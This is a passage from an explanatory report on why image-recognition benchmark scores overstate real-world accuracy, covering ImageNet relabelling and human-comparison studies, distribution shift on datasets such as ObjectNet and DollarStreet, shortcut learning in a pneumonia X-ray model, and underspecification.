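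In a test on the real data, new workers judged both sets of pictures, with 40 votes per picture. They selected the original pictures 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%, so the new set, which had appeared to lead by two points, trailed by 4.5.

Engstrom and colleagues then estimated what the models would have scored if the new pictures had been as easy to recognise as the originals. They gave more weight to the pictures that workers had selected often, until the two sets matched. This reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Because even 40 votes leave some noise, they also tried two statistical corrections. The first reduced the drop to 4.6 points and the second to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. By the second estimate, their main result, a little over eight of the 11.7 points came from the bias.

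The correction also changed the slope of the line to 1.01 ± 0.09, so better models no longer clearly lose less accuracy than worse ones. That weakens the case against adaptive overfitting but isn't evidence that any occurred. The remaining 3.6 points could come from overfitting or other differences between the pictures, and the researchers could not separate the two. Their estimate also depends on assumptions about the shape of the underlying distributions. Some workers click more readily than others, and the researchers think that allowing for this might explain more of the drop.

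For predicting how a model will perform in use, the two studies disagree less than they may seem to. Both attribute most of the drop to how clearly the pictures show the objects named in their labels. The corrected figure estimates accuracy on new pictures that are as clear as ImageNet's. A farmer photographing a leaf has no panel of workers to discard unclear shots, so he may well see a drop similar to the uncorrected one, or larger.

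### Claims of human-level accuracy

Comparisons with people also raise expectations. The most famous one began when two people took the ImageNet test for the organisers' 2014 paper about the contest. One of them labelled 1,500 pictures, with five guesses for each, and missed the official label on 5.1% of them. In early 2015 a Microsoft team reported an error rate of 4.94% for its model, in a paper whose title included the words "surpassing human-level performance". The difference of 0.16 points could easily be chance, because one person's error rate on 1,500 pictures has a margin of about a point either way.

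Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, made a much more careful comparison. Five of the researchers practised labelling ImageNet pictures for about two months and wrote a 400-page guide to its finer distinctions. They also consulted a dog show judge, because 118 of the 1,000 categories are dog breeds. Each of the five then classified the same 2,000 pictures, half from the original ImageNet and half from the rebuilt version. They could consult the guide and 100 example pictures per category. They spent a median of 26 seconds on a picture and up to 40 minutes on the hardest.

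The researchers also changed the scoring to allow several correct answers per picture. Three of them had reviewed every answer that 72 models gave for about 40,000 pictures and decided which were correct. After the test, the team checked the people's answers in the same way. The table compares the best model, which had trained on a billion Instagram pictures, with three of the five people.

| Labeller | All categories, original | All categories, rebuilt | Objects only, original | Objects only, rebuilt |
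|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Person A (lowest score) | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

The best model beat two of the five trained people on the original pictures, but all five beat it on the rebuilt set. The rebuilt set was harder for the models, which lost between 5 and 8 points, but not for the people, whose scores each differed by no more than a point between the two sets.

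The human labellers made most of their mistakes on animals. All five misclassified the same ten pictures, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. On the 590 categories of objects, even the weakest labeller beat the best model. A test with so many dog breeds favours a model that has trained on thousands of labelled pictures of terriers, and doing well on it gives little reason to expect the model to recognise a cup as well as a person does. Simon Kornblith, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, says in MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* (2023) that much of the difficulty in such benchmarks comes from obscure content, such as dog breeds that the average person can't tell apart.

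The five labellers were unusual in that they had designed the study themselves and trained intensively. Three had also seen the test pictures with their labels, though they stayed away from the data for six months before training. The two who had not seen them still beat the best model on both sets.

The models date from 2020 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to today's best systems. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues report in *When does dough become a bagel?* that the largest models later passed 90% on the stricter one-guess measure. The finding that the choice of pictures can determine whether models or people score higher still holds. A radiology product that matches doctors on one hospital's scans may fall behind them on another's, because the doctors may cope better with the change.

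### Easy pictures and faulty labels

The rebuilt test sets gave indirect evidence that ImageNet contains few hard pictures. Mayo and colleagues at MIT measured difficulty directly by timing how long people need to see a picture to recognise it.

The researchers showed participants 4,771 pictures of household objects, about half from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet, a test set of photos people took of objects in their own homes. Each picture appeared for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, and then a pattern replaced it to interrupt further visual processing. Participants chose the object from 50 categories. The researchers collected 200,382 answers and defined a picture's difficulty as the shortest viewing time at which most participants identified the object correctly.

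ImageNet and ObjectNet both consisted mostly of easy pictures, which account for nearly 90% of benchmark performance. ObjectNet's mix of difficulty was almost the same as ImageNet's, although its makers had sought more varied pictures. Volunteers in a laboratory recognised nearly all the pictures, including the hard ones, when they had ten seconds to look. Most models did much worse on the hard pictures than on the easy ones.

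The expected accuracy figure depends on the benchmark's mix of easy and hard pictures. Suppose a model correctly classifies 95% of easy pictures and 50% of hard ones. It scores 90.5% on a benchmark where 90% of the pictures are easy. If half the pictures in deployment are hard, its accuracy there is 72.5%, even though it does equally well on each kind of picture as it did on the benchmark.

An overall score can also give a misleading impression of progress. In most of the model families that Mayo and colleagues tested, larger versions improved on easy pictures but hardly at all on hard ones. The main exception was CLIP, whose models learn from pictures paired with text. Newer models may do better, and Kornblith interpreted the results as showing that the best systems were only a bit worse than people on the hard pictures. The team also cropped every picture around its object, so the experiment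 didn't test how well models find an object in a cluttered scene.

Measuring a test set's difficulty this way costs only a few hundred dollars, according to Mayo and colleagues. A seller could therefore afford to report separate scores for easy and hard pictures. Medical images would cost more because the viewers would have to be specialists.

Faulty labels often make a model look worse than it is. Shankar and colleagues found that 18.2% of the ImageNet pictures they reviewed had more than one correct label. The official label may name the background, as in a picture of a wedding couple labelled "picket fence". Across 72 models, accuracy with one guess was typically 8.9 percentage points lower when only the official label counted than when any correct label did.

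Allowing five guesses overcorrects. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a model that can recognise a turtle but not its species can be marked correct by naming all five. Five-guess accuracy was typically 7.4 percentage points higher than accuracy when the model had one guess and any correct label counted. A single model can therefore have three quite different scores on the same pictures, and a brochure may give only the highest.

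Some ImageNet labels are wrong. A 2015 study with Cornell ornithologists, cited by Shankar and colleagues, estimated that at least 4% of the dataset's bird pictures are mislabeled. Models can also learn patterns specific to the people or procedures that produced the labels. Hénaff, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2020) collected new ImageNet labels with a more robust procedure and found that recent models had improved much less on the new labels than on the original ones. Part of the apparent progress was therefore in predicting ImageNet's own labels, which is not useful outside the benchmark.

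### From a score to a wider expectation

Many users never see a test score and form their expectations from other products. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021), Hopkins and Booth interviewed 17 people who worked on machine learning at start-ups, other companies and a city government, or who invested in it. Several said that users and managers expected more than their teams could deliver. Two language-learning start-ups found that users wanted translations at least as good as Google Translate's, but the companies lacked the data and computing power to match it. Hopkins and Booth also partly blame researchers for announcing new models in the popular press, which leads people to expect the same quality everywhere.

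Developers can also trust their own tests too much. The chief operating officer of a start-up that makes diagnostic software said that its training and test pictures came from the same imaging devices, and that work with insurers was making its data more representative. The company therefore believed it was safe from unnoticed failures. Using the same devices is a good reason to trust the test score at clinics that have them, but the score doesn't measure how the software performs on other devices.

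Accuracy figures also help teams raise money. Two interviewees described teams that used them to satisfy investors, and Hopkins and Booth warn that this may discourage a team from collecting more varied data. This is plausible, because one start-up working with dog videos found that its model sometimes got worse after retraining on new data, and it avoided adding varied data until users needed it.

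These interviews help explain how high expectations arise, but they are weak evidence of how common those expectations are. The sample was small, only some of the companies worked with images, and the study relied on what interviewees believed their users wanted instead of interviewing the users.

Advertising can raise expectations beyond what any test would justify. In its case against Evolv over its sensor-based scanner, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also challenged the claim that the scanner ignored harmless belongings. Sellers of image recognition products can make the same kind of promise. Evolv had advertised good detection with few false alarms, but one school could not get both. PYMNTS's *FTC* quotes the agency's account of that school, where the scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. When officials made the scanner more sensitive,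 the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

Evolv agreed to a settlement, so these remain allegations. According to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*, the proposed terms prohibit Evolv from making false claims about detection, false alarms or how its system compares with metal detectors. The terms also let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023.

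A week after announcing the Evolv case, the agency brought one that did concern image recognition. It alleged that IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software, lacked adequate evidence for claims that its product was among the most accurate on the market and free of racial and gender bias. The company had also said it trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the agency, it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variations of them. IntelliVision settled too, and agreed not to make claims about accuracy or bias without reliable testing.

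Both cases concerned claims that allegedly lacked proper support. The complaint against Evolv used the words "false or unsupported", according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. A seller that truthfully reports a high score on clear, carefully chosen pictures is in a much stronger legal position, but its customers may end up with expectations that are just as high.

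## How the pictures met in use differ from the test pictures

Even when a seller's test score is accurate and properly supported, a customer may get worse results because of distribution shift, a systematic difference between the test pictures and the customer's own. In experiments with pre-2023 models, shifts often lowered accuracy by 30 points or more. Newer models lose much less accuracy on everyday objects and scenes, but there is less evidence of progress on household objects from some parts of the world and on specialised images.

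### Three kinds of shift

Pictures in use can differ from the test pictures in their appearance, in their mix of classes or in what their labels mean.

When appearance changes, the same objects look different, but the right answers stay the same. For example, a model that learned to find pedestrians in daylight may have to find them at night, or a hospital may buy a scanner that produces grainier images.

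The mix of classes can also change, with some becoming more common and others less. For example, a conservation group might move a wildlife camera from a valley full of deer to a hillside full of foxes. The foxes look just like those in the test set, but the model's overall accuracy will fall if it recognises deer more reliably than foxes.

When the meaning of a label changes, people give the same picture a different label. Doctors at one clinic might grade an eye photograph with a few tiny bleeds as "mild" disease, while doctors at another grade it as "moderate". A model trained on the first clinic's grades would make mistakes at the second, even on identical photographs. Correcting these mistakes requires examples graded by the second clinic's rules, so more pictures from the first clinic would not help.

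A change in the mix of day and night pictures can lower a model's overall score, just as a change in the mix of easy and hard pictures can. Suppose a model is right on 95% of day pictures and 70% of night pictures. If 90% of the test pictures were taken by day, the model scores 92.5% on the test. If half of the buyer's pictures are taken at night, it is right on only 82.5% of them.

| | Share of day images | Share of night images | Overall accuracy |
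|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5% |
| Use | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5% |

The reliability gap is ten points, although the model has not changed. A buyer with separate scores for day and night could have predicted it, but only if the night pictures in use resembled those in the test. If the test showed lit streets and the buyer's camera films an unlit car park, the 70% figure no longer applies, and the buyer can find the right figure only by testing the model on pictures from the car park.

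### How much accuracy falls

Photographs on the web usually show objects the right way up and in their usual places. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, tested models on photographs that vary both. They paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, with instructions that randomly varied how to turn the object, where to put it and where to take the picture from. A chair might lie on its side, or a kettle might stand in the bathroom, to use an example from Axios' *An obstacle course to make AI better*. The test set, also called ObjectNet, has 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories. On those 113, leading models from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet.

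TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019) reported that people generally had no trouble identifying the objects in the pictures, which fits the results of the viewing-time experiments at MIT. Most of the objects are in the centre of the picture with nothing in front of them, which should make them easier to recognise. Wrong labels don't fully explain the drop either, since a substantial drop remained after another researcher, Borji, took possible labelling problems in ObjectNet into account, according to *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020).

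Dileep George, a cofounder of the AI company Vicarious, told Axios that the result showed how much effort the field had spent "overfitting on ImageNet". But the drop could have occurred without any tuning to ImageNet's test set, because a model that has seen thousands of upright chairs and very few upturned ones is likely to struggle with upturned chairs.

ObjectNet's random instructions made odd angles and settings much more common than they are in most homes, so its drop in accuracy does not predict what an ordinary user would see. Barbu explained the intention to Axios: "We're not intentionally mean to computer systems and we should start doing that."

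Photographs by blind people are closer to real use. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari's *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* presents VizWiz-Classification, a test set of 8,900 pictures covering 200 ImageNet categories. Blind people took the pictures with their phones and sent them to sighted helpers to find out what was in them. An object was listed for a picture only if at least two of three workers agreed it was present, and a model's answer counted as correct if it matched any listed object.

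All 100 models tested scored lower than they did on ImageNet, by between 15.7 and 42.3 percentage points. The best one scored 57.2%, compared with 87.0% on ImageNet. These scores are outdated, since the leading models in the test are from around 2022.

Poor photography explains only part of the drop. On pictures without obvious flaws, the models still scored an average of about 32 points lower than on ImageNet. The table shows how much further accuracy fell with each flaw.

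| Flaw | Pictures with the flaw | Average loss compared with clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Too dark | 287 | 5.3 points |
| Blurred | 2,528 | 6.0 points |
| Badly framed | 3,755 | 7.5 points |
| Too bright | 320 | 11.1 points |
| Rotated | 1,112 | 14.6 points |
| Partly covered | 169 | 17.5 points |

Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari caution that there are too few dark, bright and partly covered pictures for firm conclusions. The comparison may also understate the overall effect of flaws, because many pictures are in both the flawed and the clean group. Two of five workers were enough to put a picture in either group.

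The overall drop is approximate. The ImageNet scores appear to cover all 1,000 categories, while the new test covers 200, so some of the drop may come from the difference in categories. But the researchers left out dog and cat breeds, which should have made the new test easier. They also kept a picture only if at least two of its five written captions named the object, which removed pictures too blurred or badly aimed for sighted people to describe. A blind person using a recognition app would take some pictures like these, and so would probably get lower accuracy than the test suggests.

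Household objects also look different around the world. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested 98 models on two collections of pictures that people had taken in their own households and labelled themselves. DollarStreet has 38,000 pictures from 54 countries, and GeoDE has 61,000 from six regions. The paper compared each model's accuracy on pictures from Europe, where models did best, with its accuracy on pictures from Africa, where they did worst.

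| Models | Europe–Africa gap on DollarStreet | Europe–Africa gap on GeoDE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNets, a family of networks from 2015 (average) | 14.5 points | 5.0 points |
| Best CLIP model | 17.0 points | 6.5 points |

The CLIP models were among the strongest in the study. As models improved on ImageNet, their accuracy on DollarStreet's European pictures rose almost twice as fast as on its African ones. Richards and colleagues report that the gap more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. That comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because a model that recognises very little anywhere can't have a large gap between regions. The increase from 14.5 to 17 points better reflects how the gap changed among useful models. On GeoDE, progress on ImageNet did not predict whether the gap would grow or shrink.

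An average can hide differences like these. If a company tests a shopping app mostly on European pictures, the app's accuracy for users in Africa may be well below the published figure.

### Whether a better test score helps

A buyer usually can't find a model that its developers tested on the buyer's kind of pictures. The obvious alternative, which works in many experiments, is to choose the model with the highest score on a standard test and hope that it also does best in use.

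In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They tested each model on pictures like its training pictures and again on pictures that differed from them, then plotted one accuracy against the other. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, they stretched the scales near the ends, so that going from 90% to 95% covers more distance on the plot than going from 50% to 55%. On many pairs of tests, the points for the different models lay close to a straight line.

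R² measures how well the line fits, and it equals 1 when every model is exactly on the line. It was 0.996 for ImageNet and its rebuilt version, and 0.984 for satellite pictures. The satellite models learned from images taken between 2002 and 2013 and were tested on images from 2016 to 2018, and their scores came from the region where they did worst. Training a model for longer, giving it more pictures of the same kind or changing its settings moved it along the line but not off it.

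As with the rebuilt ImageNet, the drop can be large even when the fit is close. On ObjectNet, Taori and colleagues found an R² of 0.95, even though every model lost a great deal of accuracy. Each shift also has its own line, which researchers can draw only after testing many models on the new pictures.

The line can also be used to check whether a model withstands a shift unusually well or is simply a better model. Taori and colleagues compare two imaginary models. Model A falls from 80% on the ordinary test to 75% on the shifted one, and model B falls from 90% to 76%. A buyer with exactly those shifted pictures should choose B, which is right slightly more often, but A is more robust because it lost only 5 points while B lost 14.

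To separate the two qualities, they define a model's effective robustness as

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy that the fitted line predicts from acc₁. The line for the rebuilt ImageNet predicts 68.6% for a model that scores 80% on the original. If such a model scored 70.6% on the rebuilt version, its effective robustness would be two percentage points. An ordinary model's effective robustness is close to zero.

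A training method can give a model high effective robustness without making it more accurate on the shifted pictures, so Taori and colleagues also measure how much the method changes accuracy on those pictures. They call this relative robustness. Some developers train models to withstand tiny, deliberate changes to the pixels. On one test with neighbouring frames of a video, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points because the training had made them less accurate overall. Their accuracy fell less than expected between the two tests mainly because it was lower to begin with.

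Few methods for making models more robust raise their accuracy on new pictures above the line, meaning the accuracy predicted from their standard test score. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions, and only training on more varied data helped with several natural shifts. The best of those models typically scored only one or two points above the line, and one trained on 300 million pictures from Google scored slightly below it. Many other methods made models better at handling artificial noise or blur, but this rarely helped with natural shifts.

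The photographs by blind people gave a similar result. Sixty of the 100 models had used methods intended to increase robustness, and on average they were almost exactly on the line. The ten models with more training data were 3.7 points above it. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari compared the models' scores on artificially damaged ImageNet pictures with their scores on the photographs with real flaws. A ten-point improvement on the artificial damage went with an improvement of only 5.6 points on the real flaws.

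### Where progress on ImageNet stops carrying over

Even when a line fits well, its slope may be so shallow that progress on the standard test brings little benefit in use. Richards and colleagues found that each point of accuracy gained on ImageNet came with a gain of 1.46 points on ObjectNet but only 0.53 on DollarStreet. Ten more points on ImageNet would therefore narrow the gap with ObjectNet by 4.6 points and widen the gap with DollarStreet by 4.7. A company that judged progress by ObjectNet would greatly overestimate how much its product was improving for households around the world.

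For other shifts, no line usefully predicts the new score from the ordinary one. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in small patches of breast tissue and tested them on slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Models that were right 95% of the time on slides from familiar hospitals scored between about 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% on the new hospital's slides, so the ordinary score was almost useless for choosing between them. Training on pictures with strong artificial variations reduced the spread but did not remove it.

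In the experiments so far, the models were tested on new pictures without any further training. In practice, a company often takes a model trained on ImageNet and trains it further on pictures from its own task, which is called fine-tuning. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, examined whether a better ImageNet model is a better starting point for this. They took 19 models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% and carefully fine-tuned each one for six practical tasks. The table shows how much each task's score rose for every ten points gained on ImageNet, among models with at least 70% ImageNet accuracy.

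| Task | Gain for ten more points on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 2.9 points |
| Identifying animals in wildlife camera pictures | 1.1 points |
| Detecting melanoma in pictures of skin | 0.5 points |
| Diagnosing disease in cassava leaves | 0.2 points |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.1 points |
| Classifying land use in satellite images | 0.0 points |

(Each task has its own measure, which the researchers put on a scale from 0 to 100.)

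Most models were already right more than 99% of the time on the satellite images, which left almost no room for improvement. That doesn't explain the result for eye disease, where the winners of a public competition on the same data scored 0.936 (1 is perfect agreement with the doctors' grades) and the researchers' own improved versions reached about 0.89. Training on artificially varied copies of the pictures was enough to raise the researchers' scores by about 0.03. The choice among modern ImageNet models made much less difference.

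The two sets of experiments tested different things, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the finding that accuracy follows a line. Miller and colleagues kept the categories the same and gave the models no new training, while Fang and colleagues changed the categories and trained every model on the new task. Most of Fang and colleagues' test pictures came from the same source as the pictures used in that training, so their results are about how to choose a model to adapt and do not measure how far its accuracy will fall in use.

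Fine-tuning alone can't explain why the gains disappeared, because earlier research had found that better ImageNet models also did better after fine-tuning on 12 other datasets. Fang and colleagues confirmed this for CIFAR-10, the benchmark of tiny pictures. All 12 datasets came from the web, as ImageNet does, while the six practical datasets did not. The researchers suggest that a large enough model can learn what web pictures are like in general, but that this may not help with pictures from a microscope or an eye clinic. The protein images don't fit this explanation neatly, since they look nothing like ImageNet and yet that task benefited most.

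A standard score is therefore a reasonable guide when a buyer will use the model unchanged, on the same categories, with pictures that differ only moderately from the test pictures. It is a poor guide for specialised pictures, especially if the buyer will retrain the model. Fang and colleagues found that a model's average result on the other practical tasks gave information about its result on a given task that its ImageNet score did not. A clinic choosing a model to adapt might therefore learn more from results on other medical images than from a public leaderboard based on web photographs.

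### How far newer models have narrowed the gap

The largest improvement on ObjectNet came from training on much more varied pictures. Richards and colleagues list a 2021 CLIP model at 76.2% on ImageNet and 72.3% on ObjectNet, a drop of about 4 points, compared with 40 to 45 points for models from 2012 to 2018. The comparison is rough because the ImageNet score covers all 1,000 categories. These scores are also dated, but they show that the large drop reported in 2019 was not a permanent limit of image recognition.

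In the same table, this model has a 17-point gap between regions on DollarStreet. More data had nearly solved the problem of odd angles and settings, but not the problem of unfamiliar households. Across the study, neither larger models nor larger training sets reduced the differences between regions.

Choosing more suitable data worked better. Richards and colleagues took a standard model trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer, which turns the features found by earlier layers into a choice of category, on pictures from DollarStreet. Its accuracy on other DollarStreet pictures rose from 23% to 77%, and the accuracy gap between regions fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. Some of that increase probably came from learning how DollarStreet uses its labels, since the original model could only choose from ImageNet's categories. But accuracy also rose from 65% to 77% on GeoDE, which supplied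 none of the new training pictures, and the gap between regions there fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points.

More recent tests examine how quickly models fail as a shift gets stronger. The same bird is hard to photograph in light, moderate and heavy snow, so *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator. Small trained additions to the generator gradually add snow or fog, for example, or make a picture look more like a cartoon. *CNS-Bench* covered 14 such changes at several strengths for 100 ImageNet categories, using an automatic filter to remove pictures that no longer showed the right object. It tested more than 40 classifiers on about 192,000 pictures.

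Which model did best sometimes depended on how strongly the pictures were changed. One network beat the others on pictures with a light painting style but did worse than them when the style was heavy. Errors rose gradually as snow got heavier, while many models failed suddenly at a particular strength of the cartoon style, perhaps because ImageNet has a "comic book" category. A single accuracy figure for "bad weather" could therefore mislead a buyer whose weather is worse than the weather in the test pictures.

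How developers trained a model made a large difference to how much accuracy it lost. Dünkel and colleagues compared versions of one network that had the same design but different training. They expressed each model's loss of accuracy as a share of the loss for AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner.

| Training | Loss compared with AlexNet's |
|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures with labels | 93% |
| A larger set of labelled pictures, then ImageNet | 72% |
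| ImageNet pictures without labels, then with labels | 64% |

The last version did best without any extra pictures, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding that only more varied data helps. Part of its advantage may come from a more accurate model, because this measure, unlike effective robustness, doesn't subtract the improvement that a better ordinary score would predict.

Generated pictures may also be too easy. A classifier did better on the researchers' generated snow, rain and fog than on real photographs of bad weather. The researchers think the real photographs also differed in other ways, such as image quality. Generated pictures are therefore useful for studying one change at a time, but in use several changes can occur together, as when a car's camera films a snowstorm through a dirty lens.

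Vision-language models have improved greatly at describing whole scenes. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared nine models released between 2017 and 2025, the latest being GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. It used 100 pictures from MS-COCO, a popular benchmark of mostly simple scenes, and 100 film frames showing complicated social situations. For each picture, 20 people each wrote a description, and others voted for the best one. The researchers then measured how close each model's description was in meaning to the winning one.

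The four older models roughly matched the lowest-ranked human descriptions on the simple scenes but did significantly worse on the film frames. For a frame of a boy laughing and yelping as a nurse gave him an injection, the 2017 model produced "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man." The five newer models came close to the highest-ranked human descriptions on both sets. They did about as well on 100 further pictures that had never been online, so they had not simply memorised the films. They also rarely missed important objects or mentioned ones that weren't there.

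This is strong evidence that the gap between simple and complicated scenes has shrunk, but it covers only 200 main pictures and one task. Software from the GPT and Gemini families measured the similarity, and the researchers checked its measurements against human ratings for only three of the older models. Film frames are usually sharp and well composed, so the study doesn't show how well the models would handle a blurred photograph taken by a blind person. Murlidaran and Eckstein warn against concluding that these models match people at every visual task, and cite research in which such models struggled with counting, orientation and spatial relations.

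Unusual viewpoints also remain difficult for some recent models. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), models had to mark which parts of a picture belonged to an object, using views from other angles. They typically did worse the further the new viewpoint was from those views.

A model that describes films well can still fail on specialised images. GPT-5, the version before GPT-5.1, did poorly in the wrist X-ray study described earlier. This fits Fang and colleagues' suggestion that learning from the web helps most with pictures like those on the web, although one small study can't confirm it.

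## What models rely on when they recognise an image

A model can lose accuracy on new pictures because it relies on a shortcut, such as a background or scanner mark that appeared with the object in its training pictures. The test pictures usually contain the same feature, so the shortcut can raise the test score without making the model more accurate for its users.

### Why training does not single out the object

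If all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a model that detects grass makes as few mistakes as one that detects cows. Training only reduces mistakes, so it does not favour detecting cows.

The grass may even come to matter more than the cow. Suppose a model measures two signals in each picture. The shape signal is 1 if the picture contains the shape of a cow and −1 if it doesn't. The grass signal is 3 or −3, because grass fills more of the picture. The model multiplies each signal by a weight and answers "cow" if the total is positive:

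total = a × shape + b × grass

Both weights start at zero, and a standard training procedure raises each one in proportion to the strength of its signal. The grass weight therefore stays three times as large as the shape weight. With a = 1 and b = 3, a cow on grass scores 1 + 9 = 10 and an empty car park scores −10, so the model classifies all pictures of these two kinds correctly. A cow on a beach scores 1 − 9 = −8, so the model classifies it as "no cow".

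Weights of a = 10 and b = 0 would give the same totals for the field and the car park, and would also give the right answer for the beach. A test on cows in fields can't distinguish these two models. Adding pictures of cows on beaches to the training data would help, but the developers would have to anticipate that case and everything else that happens to appear alongside cows.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates shortcut learning with a small network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers changed the positions. It had learned to classify the shapes by their position instead of their appearance.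 Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, because the moons were smaller.

A network's design affects which shortcuts it can learn. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which is common in image recognition, could not have used position in this way. But these networks often relied on texture, and classified a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin as an elephant.

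They also argued that larger datasets do not remove shortcuts. Later results only partly support this, since training CLIP on more varied images removed most of the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet but not the gap between regions.

### A pneumonia model and its hospitals

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Many of Mount Sinai's patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, and its labels included cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

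The researchers trained one model on Mount Sinai's X-rays, one on NIH's and one on both. The table shows each model's AUC on X-rays that were not in its training data.

| Trained on | Mount Sinai | NIH | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals did about as well on each hospital's X-rays as the model trained on that hospital alone, so its score of 0.931 on the pooled X-rays overstates the improvement.

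The pooled score is so high because AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. The published results imply that in about 74% of the pooled pairs, the patient with pneumonia was from Mount Sinai and the other was from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray gets all of these pairs right. In about 25% of pairs, both patients were from the same hospital, and this ranking is right half the time by chance. This gives an AUC of 0.74 + 0.125, or about 0.86, without using any information about the patients' lungs. Zech and colleagues tested this ranking and measured 0.861. The ranking is useless to a doctor at Mount Sinai, who only has to compare patients from that hospital.

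The researchers trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right on 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the source, because an average of 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

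That result shows only that the pneumonia model could have used the hospital to make its predictions. To test whether such models do this, the researchers made five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
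|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the models scored at the two hospitals, whichever of them had more pneumonia. This is strong evidence that the models used the hospital as a shortcut. The evidence that this shortcut made them worse elsewhere is weaker. The Indiana scores were lower for all four unequal sets, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the differences could be chance.

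In the first table, the score of the model trained on both hospitals fell the most in Indiana, from 0.931 to 0.815, but was still the highest of the three there. Its reliability gap may therefore have been large mainly because the shortcut had inflated its expected score.

A model trained and used at a single hospital can still rely on shortcuts. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%).

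### Equal test scores, different behaviour

The hospital shortcut raised the test score, but often a model scores the same whether or not it uses a shortcut, as with the two sets of weights for cows. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test. These models may behave very differently on other pictures.

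The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the model's starting parameters. They also took a larger network already trained on 300 million pictures and fine-tuned it 30 times, varying only the random elements of fine-tuning. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation across versions in brackets. The damaged pictures are from the ImageNet test set, with the strongest level of artificial damage.

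| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undamaged | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

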